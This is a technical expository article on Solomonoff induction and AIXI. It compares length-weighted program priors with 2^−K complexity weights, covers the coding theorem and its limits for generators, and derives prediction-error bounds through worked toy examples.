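# Complexity-weighted priors over generating programs in Solomonoff induction and AIXI

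## What does it mean to weight generating programs by complexity?

Solomonoff induction is a method for predicting the next symbol of a sequence from the symbols before it, without prior knowledge of the process that produces them. Ray Solomonoff developed it in the early 1960s. The method considers every computer program whose output agrees with the data so far, gives each one a weight that halves with every extra bit of program length, and uses these weights to average the programs' predictions for the next symbol. No computer can carry out the full calculation, so the method serves mainly as an ideal for practical methods to approximate.

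AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is an idealised agent that uses the same kind of average to predict the results of each possible action. At every step it takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

Both constructions rest on a prior, meaning the weights that the programs hold before any data arrive.

### Predicting a sequence from an unknown source

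A process called the generator produces a sequence one symbol at a time. The sequence might be a weather record, a stock price or the 1, 4, 9, 16 of an IQ test (Hutter, 2007, *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*). The generator can follow a strict rule, such as "print zeros forever", be random, like a fair coin, or mix the two. *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009* (Gács and Vitányi, 2011) describes a sequence whose even-numbered digits are the binary digits of π and whose odd-numbered digits are random. The predictor sees only the symbols and has to state a probability for each possible next one.

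Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) argue in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* that problems such as classification can be turned into sequence prediction by writing the cases and their labels in a single row and leaving the last label blank.

A Bayesian predictor starts with a list of candidate generators and gives each candidate ν a positive prior weight w(ν), with the weights adding up to at most 1. If ν(x) is the probability that ν produces a sequence beginning with the string x, then the predictor's own probability for x is the sum of w(ν)·ν(x) over all candidates. After the predictor observes x, Bayes' rule changes the weight of ν to w(ν)·ν(x) divided by that sum.

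Suppose the list holds only "zeros forever" and "fair coin", at weight 1/2 each, and the data are 000. "Zeros forever" assigns these data probability 1 and "fair coin" assigns them 1/8, so their weights are now 8/9 and 1/9. The probability that the next symbol is 0 is 8/9 + (1/9)(1/2) = 17/18. If a 1 ever appears, the weight of "zeros forever" drops to 0 and stays there.

Equal weights are a natural default for a finite list. They are impossible for an infinite list, because any fixed positive weight, added up infinitely often, exceeds 1. Statisticians often work instead with a continuum of candidates, such as all coins with a bias between 0 and 1, and spread the weight evenly over it. Pierre-Simon Laplace did this two centuries ago and found that after n ones in a row, the next symbol is a 1 with probability (n+1)/(n+2). From 5,000 years of sunrises, he calculated a 1 in 1,826,215 chance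 that the sun would not rise the next day.

Hutter points out a problem with spreading prior weight over a continuum. The exact law "every symbol is 1" is a single point in the continuum, so it has weight zero, and Bayes' rule can never raise a zero weight. On Laplace's assumptions, after a run of n ones, the chance that the next k symbols are all ones is (n+1)/(n+k+1), which falls towards zero as k grows, however large n is. A countable list (one whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on) with a positive weight on every member avoids this problem, but some members must then get far more weight than others. Solomonoff proposed basing each generator's weight on the length of its description.

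### Machines that read programs

The length of a description means little unless the language is specified. The theory uses Turing machines, a simple model of a computer that Alan Turing introduced in 1936. A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape according to a fixed table of rules.

The monotone machine is the kind suited to prediction. Solomonoff (2013), in *The Application of Algorithmic Probability to Problems in Artificial Intelligence*, a paper he wrote in the 1980s, gives it a one-way input tape, a one-way output tape, and a work tape that moves in both directions. The machine cannot erase or change what it has printed, so if the input s makes it print y, then s with more bits on the end also makes it print y, possibly followed by more symbols. This is useful when data keep arriving, because a program that has printed the first thousand symbols correctly can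 print the next without changing them.

A universal machine can imitate every other machine. Gács and Vitányi require that for each machine T there is a fixed finite string r, describing T, such that the universal machine, given r followed by any program p, prints exactly what T would print given p. Supplying r is much like installing an interpreter to run programs written in another language.

### Prefix-free codes, Kraft's inequality and K

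Giving each string of n bits the weight 2^−n, the obvious way to turn length into weight, fails because the weights sum to infinity. There are 2^n strings of length n, so the strings of each length have total weight 1, and there are infinitely many lengths. Solomonoff met this problem in his first report on the subject, in 1960, and dealt with it by adding a shrinking factor that Gács and Vitányi call ad hoc.

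The lasting remedy was to count only programs that form a prefix-free code, a set of strings in which none is the beginning of another. The set {0, 10, 110, 111} has this property. The set {0, 01} lacks it, because a reader who has just seen a 0 cannot tell whether the codeword is complete. For any prefix-free code, Kraft's inequality holds:

sum of 2^−(length of p), over all codewords p, ≤ 1.

The chance that a long run of fair coin tosses begins with a particular codeword of n bits is 2^−n. In a prefix-free code, no codeword is the beginning of another, so a run can begin with at most one codeword. The chances for all the codewords therefore add up to at most 1. For {0, 10, 110, 111}, they are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which add up to exactly 1. With two one-bit codewords and a two-bit codeword, the chances would add up to 1.25, so no prefix-free code has those lengths.

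Kolmogorov complexity, K, takes its name from the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov. K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a fixed universal machine print x and stop, where the valid programs form a prefix-free code. Rathmanner and Hutter compare two thousand-digit numbers. One consists of a thousand 9s, and a short loop prints it. The other is random, and the shortest program for it has to contain more or less the whole number. (The phrase "a random thousand-digit number" is shorter, but it fits a great many numbers and so describes none of them completely.)

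The prefix-free condition makes descriptions slightly longer. A typical number near one million takes about 20 bits in binary, and a bound that Hutter gives allows roughly 9 more to mark where the number ends, plus a constant that depends on the machine.

For an object other than a string, K is the complexity of a standard written description of the object, so K(ν) is the complexity of a generator ν's description. The shortest programs for different objects form a prefix-free code, so by Kraft's inequality the weights 2^−K(ν) add up to at most 1, even over an infinite list of generators. These weights are the standard choice for the prior weight w(ν). A mixture of generators with these weights agrees, up to a constant factor, with the distribution that the next definition builds directly from programs.

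No algorithm computes K. A search can find shorter and shorter programs for a string, but failing to find a shorter one does not prove that none exists. Solomonoff notes that however long we have looked, we might still find a regularity "if we looked for 10 minutes more".

### The universal distribution M

Fix a universal monotone machine U. A program p is minimal for the string x if U, on reading p, prints something that begins with x, and would not do so if p lost its last bit. The universal distribution is

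M(x) = sum of 2^−(length of p), over all programs p that are minimal for x.

The program may keep running after it outputs x, even forever. The predicted probability that the symbol a follows x is M(xa)/M(x), where xa is x with a on the end.

If a fair coin toss sets each bit of the machine's input tape, the tape begins with a given n-bit program with probability 2^−n, which is that program's weight. The minimal programs for x form a prefix-free set, so at most one of them can appear at the start of the tape, and their probabilities add. M(x) is therefore the probability that a universal machine given random input bits prints something beginning with x.

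Counting inputs gives the same answer. Among the 2^L input strings of some large length L, exactly 2^(L−n) begin with a given minimal program of n bits, a fraction 2^−n of the total. Rathmanner and Hutter emphasize this point. Giving every input of length L the same weight seems impartial, yet a program one bit shorter has twice the influence because twice as many inputs begin with it. The preference for simplicity therefore doesn't need a separate rule. The impartiality applies only to the machine's inputs. If every output string of a given length were equally likely, the past would carry no information about the next symbol.

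### A toy machine

M is incomputable for a universal machine, but a very small machine shows how the sum behaves. Suppose a monotone machine recognises four programs. The program 0 prints zeros forever, 10 prints 0101… forever, 110 prints ones forever, and 111 copies the remaining input bits to the output. If those input bits are coin tosses, 111 behaves as a fair coin.

Three programs are minimal for the string 0. They are 0 itself, 10, and 1110, which is the copying program followed by one toss that came up 0. Hence

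M(0) = 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/16 = 0.8125.

For the string 01, only the programs 10 and 11101 remain, so M(01) = 1/4 + 1/32 = 0.28125. After a first 0, the probability that the next bit is 1 is 0.28125/0.8125, or about 0.346. Another 0 is more likely because the shortest program outputs zeros forever.

If two more symbols make the data 010, that rules out "zeros forever", and M(010) = 1/4 + 1/64 = 0.265625. Adding a 1 gives M(0101) = 1/4 + 1/128 = 0.2578125. The probability that a 1 follows 010 is therefore M(0101)/M(010), or about 0.971. The table gives each program's share of the total as the data come in.

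| Program | Output | Share before any data | Share after 0 | Share after 010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0000… | 0.500 | 0.615 | 0 |
| 10 | 0101… | 0.250 | 0.308 | 0.941 |
| 110 | 1111… | 0.125 | 0 | 0 |
| 111 | copies the coin tosses | 0.125 | 0.077 | 0.059 |

These are the shares that Bayes' rule would give to four generators with prior weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The copying program's share falls because it needs another coin toss for each symbol, and each toss has only an even chance of matching the data, while the program 10 matches the data without further tosses. If the data had been 011, only the copying program would have matched, and the prediction would have dropped back to 1/2.

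The toy machine has only four programs, so it is not universal and can never predict a pattern such as 001001…, however long the pattern continues. A universal machine has a program for every computable pattern and can also simulate the toy machine. If a description of the toy machine takes 20 bits, the two-bit program 10 becomes a 22-bit program on the universal machine and contributes 2^−22 to the sum.

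### Missing probability and approximation from below

The probabilities of the possible next symbols always add up to 1 on the toy machine, but they add up to less than 1 on a universal machine because some programs print a few symbols and then run forever without printing any more.

The effect appears if we change the toy machine so that program 110 prints a single 1 and then nothing more. M(1) is still 1/8 + 1/16 = 3/16, but only the copying program prints a second symbol, so M(10) and M(11) are 1/32 each. Given a first 1, the next symbol is 0 with probability 1/6 and 1 with probability 1/6. The remaining 2/3 is the probability that no further symbol comes.

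A function with this kind of leak is a semimeasure. It assigns the empty string a probability of at most 1, and every string x at least as much probability as x0 and x1 together. An ordinary probability measure is the special case in which nothing leaks. Solomonoff disliked the leak and preferred to rescale the predictions to add up to 1, which would make them 1/2 each in the example. Gács and Vitányi report that he had a long technical argument about this with the mathematicians Leonid Levin and Robert Solovay.

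M is also lower semicomputable, which means that an algorithm can approximate its value from below. To approximate M(x), the algorithm runs all inputs of up to 10 bits for 10 steps and adds up the weights of the minimal programs that have printed x by then. It repeats this with 11 bits and 11 steps, and so on. The total never falls, and it tends to M(x), but we can't tell at any stage how close it is, because a program that hasn't yet printed x may still do so later.

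These defects cannot be removed by admitting only well-behaved generators and requiring a computable predictor, because no computable predictor eventually learns every computable sequence. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, gives a short version of the argument, which goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Given any computable predictor, an algorithm can calculate the predictor's probabilities for the next symbol at each step and write down a symbol to which the predictor gave 1/2 or less. The resulting sequence is computable, but the predictor never comes to expect it. Levin got around this by widening the class of candidates to all lower semicomputable semimeasures. M is a universal member of this wider class, meaning that it gives every string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that any other member gives it.

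Sterkenburg is not satisfied with the escape, and he has a point. M(x) can be approximated from below, but a prediction is a ratio of two such numbers, and he proves that the ratio can't be approximated in the same way. Its estimates eventually converge, but they can move both up and down before then, so someone who needs a forecast has to stop at an arbitrary moment. M is best understood as a mathematical definition of a predictor rather than a procedure that anybody could follow.

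### Origins

Solomonoff raised the problem of continuing a sequence at the 1956 Dartmouth workshop on artificial intelligence. John McCarthy, one of the organisers, suggested that a machine that printed the known part and kept running might give a reasonable continuation, but according to Gács and Vitányi the participants took the idea no further. Solomonoff developed it in a 1960 report and then in a two-part paper. He admits in the abstract of *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (1964) that "few rigorous results are presented". Kolmogorov reached the notion of complexity independently in 1963 and 1964, through information theory and randomness, and his references to Solomonoff from 1968 onward drew attention to the earlier work. Kolmogorov's student Levin made the theory rigorous. Zvonkin and Levin (1970), in *The complexity of finite objects*, define semicomputable measures,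 prove that a universal one exists, and remark that it matches what people intuitively mean by "a priori probability". In 1978 Solomonoff published a proof that the predictions of M converge to the true probabilities whenever the generator is computable. Hutter extended the prior from predictors to agents with AIXI in 2000.

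## Is weighting programs by length the same as weighting hypotheses by complexity?

Solomonoff induction has two standard descriptions: the distribution M, produced by feeding random bits to a universal machine, and the average of all generators ν, weighted by 2^−K(ν). Textbooks use the two interchangeably, which is usually harmless. But M assigns probabilities to data, while 2^−K(ν) is a weight on a generator, so M and the weights can't be the same object.

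The definition of M also contains a less familiar set of weights. The weight on a generator ν, written P(ν) here, is the probability that random input bits begin with a description of ν. Leon Lang's *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* calls these weights the a priori prior and builds the theory on them instead of on K.

### M is exactly a mixture

On a universal machine U, a program that produces output consists of a header, which describes some monotone machine T, and the input that U passes to T. The headers form a prefix-free code, so each program splits into header and input in only one way. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011) use this in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* to group by header the terms of the sum that defines M.

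A program with an h-bit header and an n-bit input has weight 2^−h · 2^−n. Add this up over all the minimal inputs that make T print x, and the result is 2^−h times the probability that T prints x when its input is coin tosses. Therefore

M(x) = sum over all headers of 2^−(length of header) · ν_T(x),

where ν_T is the distribution that T produces from coin tosses. Different headers can describe machines with the same output distribution. If P(ν) is the total of 2^−(length of header) over every header whose machine produces ν, the formula becomes

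M(x) = sum over all generators ν of P(ν) · ν(x).

This is an exact equality, with no constant factor. It covers every lower semicomputable semimeasure, because Levin showed that some monotone machine produces each of them. The machine runs the algorithm that approximates ν from below, and whenever the estimate of ν(x) goes up, it sets aside enough unused input strings for x to make up the difference. (The empty string is an exception, since a machine always gives it probability 1.)

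The toy machine from the previous section shows what P adds up. Suppose we change its program 110 to print zeros forever too, by a different method. "Zeros forever" then has the headers 0 and 110, so its weight is 1/2 + 1/8 = 5/8. The shortest header alone would give it 1/2.

### Why the 2^−K mixture is close to M

Now number the generators ν₁, ν₂, ν₃ and so on in a computable list, and let K(i) be the complexity of the number i, which serves as the description of the generator. The universal mixture with the standard weights is

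ξ(x) = sum over i of 2^−K(i) · ν_i(x).

M is a lower semicomputable semimeasure, so it appears on the list at some position j. The sum ξ(x) therefore includes the term 2^−K(j) · M(x) and is at least that large. Conversely, an algorithm can approximate ξ from below, because it can do so for each weight and each generator. Some monotone machine therefore produces ξ, and if the header for that machine has h bits, M(x) is at least 2^−h · ξ(x). Each distribution is a component of the other, so their ratio stays between two fixed positive numbers, however long x is.

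The proof hardly uses K. It works for any positive weights that add up to at most 1 and that an algorithm can approximate from below, such as 1/(i(i+1)) for the i-th generator (1/2, 1/6, 1/12, …). Lang concludes that the 2^−K weights are "ultimately arbitrary". That is fair as a comment on this theorem, but the 2^−K weights do have an optimality property that matters for error bounds.

### One distribution, several sets of weights

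Two mixtures can give the same probabilities to all data and still have different weights, as a small example from the discussion under Lang's post shows. Take two generators, ν₀ and ν₁, and let ν be the generator that tosses a fair coin once and behaves as either ν₀ or ν₁ from then on. A mixture that gives weight 1/3 to each of ν, ν₀ and ν₁ is the same distribution as a mixture that gives weight 1/2 to each of ν₀ and ν₁.

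Suppose ν₀ prints zeros forever and ν₁ prints ones forever. Both mixtures assign probability 1/2 to the first symbol being 0 and probability 1 to every later symbol repeating it, so their predictions are always the same. But after a first 0, the mixture of two generators gives ν₀ all the weight, while the mixture of three gives 2/3 to ν₀ and 1/3 to ν, which also fits the data.

Many different weightings of the generators give the same M. Some headers describe universal machines, and the distribution of a universal machine is already a mixture of all the generators. We could redistribute the weight of such a header among the generators in its mixture without changing M.

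A commenter under the post objected that, in that case, the choice of weights is only notation. Lang had called the difference practical and then withdrew the word. The objection is right for prediction, but it fails for variants of AIXI that use the weights themselves, such as knowledge-seeking agents, which value an observation by how much information they expect it to give about which hypothesis is true. In the example, the first symbol carries 1 bit of such information under the mixture of two generators, 2/3 of a bit under the mixture of three, and none if ν is the only hypothesis. Such an agent would put three different values on the same observation, depending on how its designer wrote down the prior. Another commenter called this arguably a defect of those agents, which seems right.

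### The coding theorem

P(ν) sums the weights of all the headers for ν, whereas complexity depends only on the shortest description. Suppose a generator has 2^60 headers of 160 bits each and none shorter. Together they give it a weight of 2^60 · 2^−160 = 2^−100, but its shortest description alone would give it only 2^−160. This could happen if a description has to specify many details that don't affect the output, such as the coordinate system used in a physical law.

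The coding theorem, which Levin and others proved in the 1970s, rules this out for finite strings. Let m(x) be the probability that a universal machine of the kind used to define K prints exactly x and stops when its input is coin tosses. Then K(x) and −log₂ m(x) differ by at most a constant, the same for all x.

Half of this is obvious, because the shortest program for x contributes 2^−K(x) to m(x), so m(x) is at least that large. The other half requires showing that x has a short program whenever its total probability is high. Gács (2021) proves this in *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* as follows.

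1. Run all programs in parallel. Whenever the programs that have stopped so far show that m(x) exceeds 2^−k, for some x and k not yet noted, cut a fresh piece of length 2^−(k+1) from the interval between 0 and 1, and assign it to x.
2. The pieces for a single x halve in length each time, so together they take up no more than m(x). The pieces for all strings therefore fit into the interval.
3. A binary string of n bits corresponds to the numbers whose binary expansion begins with it, an interval of length 2^−n. Every piece contains such an interval at least a quarter as long as itself, and its binary string becomes a codeword for x.
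4. The largest piece for x yields a codeword at most 4 bits longer than −log₂ m(x). Anyone can decode it by repeating the procedure until the piece that contains it turns up.

The decoder is one fixed program, so K(x) is at most −log₂ m(x) plus a constant. If 2^60 programs of 160 bits all print x, then some program of about 100 bits prints it too. Gács also deduces that no string has more than a fixed number of shortest programs.

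The theorem depends on programs that stop. M(x) also counts programs that print x and carry on, so K(x) can be larger than −log₂ M(x) by up to about the complexity of the length of x. For example, M gives a run of n zeros at least some fixed positive probability for every n, because it counts the program that prints zeros forever, but a program that prints exactly n zeros and then stops has to specify n.

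### Why the proof does not reach generators

Step 1 of the proof works because running a program can show that it prints x and stops. But no finite run can show that a program produces the distribution ν, since two distributions may agree on the first million strings and differ on the next. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide such questions about program behaviour in general. So there seems to be no way to approximate P(ν) from below, which is needed to start constructing the codewords.

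Lang makes this point to counter an assumption common in online discussions. The researcher Nate Soares had proposed measuring a function's complexity by the total weight of all programs that compute it, and several commenters replied that this must equal ordinary complexity up to a constant. They were applying the coding theorem outside the setting where it had been proved. Lang thinks the theorem probably fails for generators, but has no counterexample.

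A coding theorem can hold even when the usual proof fails. Banerjee (2026), in *A Geometric Coding Theorem*, considers programs that compute a reversible rearrangement of all binary strings which leaves exactly one string, x, in place. Such a program describes x indirectly. No algorithm can list all these programs, so the usual proof fails at the same point. The coding theorem still holds because one fixed procedure converts any such program into an ordinary program for x, and another converts it back, adding only a constant number of bits. However, these conversions rely on the function having a corresponding finite string, which a generator lacks.

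The closest result to a coding theorem for generators concerns programs that may run forever, listing the members of a set of numbers. In *Enumerating Complexity Revisited* (2023), Shekhovtsov, Vereshchagin and Zakharov prove that if a machine given random input lists exactly the set S with probability 2^−k, then some program of 2k bits, give or take a term of order log k, also lists S. Robert Solovay proved the same result with 3k in place of 2k in 1977. It is not known whether about k bits are enough, as they are for programs that stop.

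The result applies to generators because each one corresponds to such a set. Gács defines a function as lower semicomputable when an algorithm can list all the rational numbers below its values, and that list determines the function. A generator with P(ν) = 2^−100 must therefore have a description of about 200 bits, ignoring smaller terms. As far as anyone knows, the generator with 2^60 headers of 160 bits is still possible. The result rules out a generator with the same total weight and no description under 1,000 bits, unless the smaller terms are in fact very large.

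The factor of 2 in 2k comes from a two-player game. One player moves a unit mass of ants, which represent random inputs, and the other moves a number of cats, which represent short programs. Ants and cats sit on finite sets and can move only to larger sets, because a machine cannot take back a number it has listed. The second player must keep a cat on every set that holds at least a fraction ε of the ants. If cats could move back, 1/ε of them would be enough. Under the actual rules, 1/ε cats are sometimes too few (4 cats lose when ε is 1/4). The best known strategy uses on the order of 1/ε² cats, and the exponent in that number becomes the factor of 2 in 2k.

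### Choosing between the two weightings

Lang compares P(ν) and 2^−K(i) as foundations for the theory and somewhat reluctantly prefers K. An algorithm can approximate the 2^−K weights from below, but probably no algorithm can do so for P. This is consistent with the formula of Wood and colleagues, in which the weight of each header, 2^−(length of header), is easy to compute. The difficulty arises only when we add up the weights of all the headers that belong to one generator, because there is no general method for identifying them.

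The 2^−K weights also change by at most a constant factor when we measure K on another machine. The weights in P do not have this property. Lang credits the argument to Cole Wyeth. One version uses a second universal machine that accepts a header only if the header appears twice in a row. Each header now takes twice as many bits, so a generator that had weight 2^−20 has at most 2^−40, one that had 2^−1000 has at most 2^−2000, and no constant factor covers all these changes. M still changes by at most a constant factor, because the second machine can simulate the first. But it does so under a single header, and P assigns that header's weight to the first machine's whole distribution, not to the generators inside it.

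P has the advantage of needing fewer choices. Fixing U determines both P and the exact formula for M. The 2^−K weights need another machine on which to measure K, and even then they reproduce M only up to a constant. Lang mentions a theorem in a 2024 textbook by Hutter, David Quarel and Elliot Catt showing that a suitable pair of machines makes the match exact, but doubts that anyone could justify that pair in advance.

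Wyeth has suggested reconciling the two weightings with a computable list in which every generator appears exactly once. On a machine built around such a list, P and the 2^−K weights would agree up to a constant, because specifying a generator would amount to printing its number, and the coding theorem applies to numbers. Such lists, called Friedberg numberings, exist for computable functions, but nobody in the discussion knew whether one exists for lower semicomputable semimeasures.

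### Which distributions count as universal

If we let U vary, the relation between programs and mixtures becomes exact. Wood and colleagues prove that every universal mixture whose weights an algorithm can approximate from below is the M of some universal machine, again apart from the empty string. To build the machine, they break each weight into powers of 1/2 and give each piece a header of the matching length. A generator with weight 3/8, for example, gets one header of 2 bits and one of 3 bits, since 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8. The mixture with 2^−K weights is therefore the M of a universal machine, though in general not of the machine we started with. This result justifies treating the two definitions as equivalent, as later work such as *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) does.

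It also weakens the idea that program length is what makes these priors special. A mixture that puts 99% of its weight on one very complicated generator is also the M of some universal machine, one with a very short header for that generator. Sterkenburg (2015), in *A generalized characterization of algorithmic probability*, goes further and replaces the fair coin that supplies the input bits. If the coin instead lands on 0 nine times out of ten, a program of twenty zeros has probability 0.12 and a program of twenty ones has probability 10^−20, although they are equally long. Sterkenburg proves that the universal machines suited to this coin yield exactly the same class of distributions as before. The same holds for any computable source of bits that gives no single infinite sequence a positive probability. Rathmanner and Hutter's argument from impartiality, which treats all inputs of equal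 length alike, therefore describes one way of writing the prior down and can't be what distinguishes the class.

A lower semicomputable semimeasure is dominant if, like M, it falls below every other one by at most a constant factor. All universal mixtures are dominant, but Wood and colleagues show that some dominant semimeasures are not universal mixtures. In a universal mixture, the probabilities of x0 and x1 always sum to less than the probability of x, because for any program that prints x, a slightly longer one runs it until it has printed as many symbols as x contains and then stops printing. A counterexample can be built from any dominant semimeasure δ by giving the first symbols 0 and 1 probability 1/2 each and every longer string half the probability δ gives it. The result is at most a factor of 2 below δ, so it is still dominant, but it cannot be a universal mixture because it loses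 no probability before the first symbol. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, explains this by noting that a machine that always prints a first symbol cannot imitate one that never prints anything.

The usual proof that predictions converge uses only dominance, so it also covers dominant priors that are not universal mixtures. Wood and colleagues left open whether the extra structure of a universal mixture benefits a predictor.

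### What a constant factor allows

Two distributions that agree up to a constant factor can still give opposite forecasts. Suppose one generator prints zeros forever, and another prints ten zeros and then ones forever. One predictor gives the first generator 1,000 times the weight of the second, and another predictor does the reverse. The probabilities the two predictors assign to any string differ by a factor of at most 1,000. Yet after ten zeros, the first predictor assigns probability 99.9% to the next symbol being a 0, while the second assigns the same probability to a 1.

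The constant does limit the total disagreement. A predictor's loss is commonly measured by adding up −log₂ of the probability it gave to each symbol that occurred, and this sum equals −log₂ of the probability it gave to the whole string. A factor of 1,000 can therefore separate the two total losses by at most log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, on data of any length. In the example, the predictors reach this limit on a single symbol and agree from then on. For M and the 2^−K mixture, the limit is the length of a description of one on the machine of the other. The theorem doesn't bound that length or determine when the disagreement occurs, so equality up to a constant may guarantee very little about predictions from a short record of data.

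The choice of weights also affects the loss bound we can prove for a predictor, even when the predictor stays the same. If a mixture gives ν the weight w, the mixture's loss exceeds that of ν by at most −log₂ w bits. In the example with ν₀ and ν₁, a weight of 1/2 guarantees that the mixture loses at most 1 bit more than "zeros forever", while a weight of 1/3 gives a weaker bound of 1.58 bits, though the actual loss is 1 bit with either weight. Similarly, if a generator has P(ν) = 2^−100 and a shortest description of 160 bits, weighting by P gives a bound of 100 bits, and weighting by complexity gives a bound of about 160 bits.

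## How does prediction error depend on the complexity of the true generator?

With the standard weights 2^−K(ν), the universal mixture's log loss is at most K(ν) bits higher than that of any generator ν on the same data. If ν is the true generator μ, this inequality also limits how much the mixture's forecasts can differ from the true probabilities, and the total expected error over an infinite sequence is at most K(μ) ln 2. Hutter bases all his error estimates in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* on this inequality.

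### From dominance to a bound on total error

The theorem assumes that the data come from a computable measure μ, which means that an algorithm can calculate μ's probabilities to any desired accuracy and that the sequence never ends. The universal mixture ξ averages over a set of semimeasures that includes every computable measure, so μ has a positive weight, w(μ) = 2^−K(μ). The theorem makes no other assumptions, so each symbol may depend on all the earlier ones, and the generator's rule may change over time.

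The proof has four steps.

1. Dominance. The sum ξ(x) includes the term w(μ)·μ(x), so ξ(x) ≥ w(μ)·μ(x) and ln(μ(x)/ξ(x)) ≤ ln(1/w(μ)) for every string x that μ can produce.
2. Relative entropy. Average ln(μ(x)/ξ(x)) over all strings of length n, weighting each by its probability under μ. The result, D_n, is the relative entropy between μ and ξ. None of the averaged numbers exceeds ln(1/w(μ)), so D_n doesn't exceed it either.
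3. Chain rule. The probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of its symbols, each given the symbols before it. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, so D_n is the sum of the expected values of d_t, the relative entropy between the two forecasts for symbol t alone.
4. Distance. The squared Hellinger error at step t, written h_t, is the sum of (√μ(a) − √ξ(a))² over the possible next symbols a, where μ(a) and ξ(a) are the two forecast probabilities. It never exceeds d_t. To see this, apply the inequality −ln u ≥ 1 − u to u = √(ξ(a)/μ(a)). This shows that d_t is at least 2 minus twice the sum of √(μ(a)·ξ(a)), and expanding the squares shows that h_t is at most that.

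Writing E for the average over data from μ, we get

sum over all t of E[h_t] ≤ ln(1/w(μ)) = K(μ) ln 2.

The right-hand side doesn't depend on the number of steps, so the bound covers an infinite sequence. It also holds for M if we add a constant to the right-hand side, because M and ξ agree up to a constant factor.

If K(μ) = 20, the total expected error is at most 20 × 0.693, or 13.9. Each step with an error above 0.01 adds more than 0.01 to the total, so the expected number of such steps is at most about 1,390. For scale, a forecast of 60% heads for a fair coin has a squared Hellinger error of about 0.01.

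The total error can exceed the bound on its average, but is unlikely to exceed it by much. Hutter cites a sharper result, under which the probability that the total error exceeds K(μ) ln 2 by c or more is at most e^(−c/2). For the 20-bit generator, the total exceeds 23.9 with probability below 0.7%.

The average expected error over the first n steps is at most K(μ) ln 2/n, which is small once n is much larger than K(μ). *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) accordingly treats extrapolation as solved, given unlimited computing time, once the sequence is sufficiently longer than the description of its generator.

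### Deterministic sequences

A deterministic generator μ assigns probability 1 to every beginning of the one sequence it produces, so by dominance the mixture ξ assigns each beginning a probability of at least 2^−K(μ). The log loss of ξ on the entire sequence is therefore at most K(μ) bits. Each step at which ξ assigns the correct symbol a probability below one half adds more than 1 bit to this loss. If K(μ) = 20, there can be at most 20 such steps, however long the sequence is.

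The weights show why. At each of these steps, more than half of the remaining weight belongs to generators that the next symbol contradicts, at least in part, and Bayes' rule removes it. The total weight starts at 1 or less and can never fall below 2^−20, the weight of the true generator, so it can halve at most 20 times. (A predictor that follows only its single best program may eliminate just one program per mistake, and its bound is exponentially worse.)

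No predictor could do much better than this for all generators at once. Consider the 2^k sequences that begin with k arbitrary bits and continue with zeros forever. At each of the first k steps, half of the sequences consistent with the bits seen so far contradict the predictor's guess, so it makes k/2 mistakes on average. None of these sequences has a complexity much above k. The underlying reason, given in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* (Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber, 2007), is that a binary symbol can provide at most one bit of information about its generator.

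### How many errors, but not when

The theorem bounds the sum of the errors but not when they occur. A generator that prints a million ones and then zeros forever has a short description, because a million is an easy number to describe. On data from this generator, the mixture predicts well for a long time and then makes one large error when the zeros begin, since nothing in the first million symbols indicates the change. No one can tell from a record of good forecasts how much of the K(μ) ln 2 bound remains, because that requires knowing μ.

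Hutter works out what M predicts after n ones in a row, as in a record of daily sunrises. M assigns the next symbol being 0 a probability of 2^−K(n), up to a constant factor. For most n this is no more than 1/n, but it is far higher when n is simple. Describing 2^20 takes only about as many bits as describing 20, whereas a typical number close to 2^20 takes about 20 bits more. M therefore assigns a 0 roughly a million times more probability after 2^20 ones than after a typical number of ones close to 2^20, again up to a constant factor. The probabilities have a finite sum over all n, so high ones can't be frequent.

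Hutter concedes that this looks odd, but points out that people did expect software to fail on 1 January 2000. The comparison is weak, since they expected failures because many programs stored the year in two digits, not because the number of days up to that date was simple. His better reply is that we rarely know when a sequence began, and averaging over the possible starting points smooths out the spikes.

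Guarantees for individual steps exist for narrower classes. When every candidate is a coin with a fixed bias, Hutter bounds the expected error at step n by a constant times K(θ)/n, where θ is the true bias.

### The complexity of the generator and the complexity of the data

K(μ) measures the complexity of the generator, and the data it produces may be far more complex. A program that simulates a fair coin takes a few bits, but the outcome of 1,000 tosses almost always has a complexity of nearly 1,000 bits or more, because short programs are too few to describe more than a tiny fraction of the possible outcomes. Even a predictor that uses the true probabilities loses 1 bit per toss, or 1,000 bits in total, and this is the best achievable loss. The theorem bounds only the mixture's excess over that loss. The excess is at most K(μ) bits, which is small here, so the mixture loses at most 1,000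 + K(μ) bits in total.

The same 1,000 bits could also come from a deterministic program that stores and prints them. A predictor that knew this program would have zero loss. The program has a complexity of about 1,000 bits, so the theorem bounds the mixture's excess loss at about 1,000 bits. The mixture makes the same forecasts and has the same loss in both cases, but its loss is compared with that of a different predictor. The digits of π look random, but a short program computes them, so the mixture's total loss on them stays below a fixed limit however many digits it predicts.

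K(μ) also includes the complexity of every process that shapes the data, even those that don't interest the user. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, imagine training a classifier to tell black-and-white films from colour films. The classification rule is simple, but if the films and their labels form one sequence, its generator must also produce realistic films, which makes K(μ) enormous. The bound then puts almost no useful limit on errors on the labels.

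Bauwens and Kuznetsov show that it is partly true that the errors on the labels alone depend only on the complexity of the rule. Suppose a k-bit program computes the rule within a fixed computable time limit. If the probability that M gives to the wrong label each time is raised to a fixed power γ greater than 1, the sum of the results is at most of order k^(1+γ), ignoring logarithmic factors. This fails for γ = 1, where the sum can be infinite even if every label is 0. The failure requires a sequence of inputs that no computable generator has a positive chance of producing. A version of M that takes the inputs as given and predicts only the labels avoids the problem.

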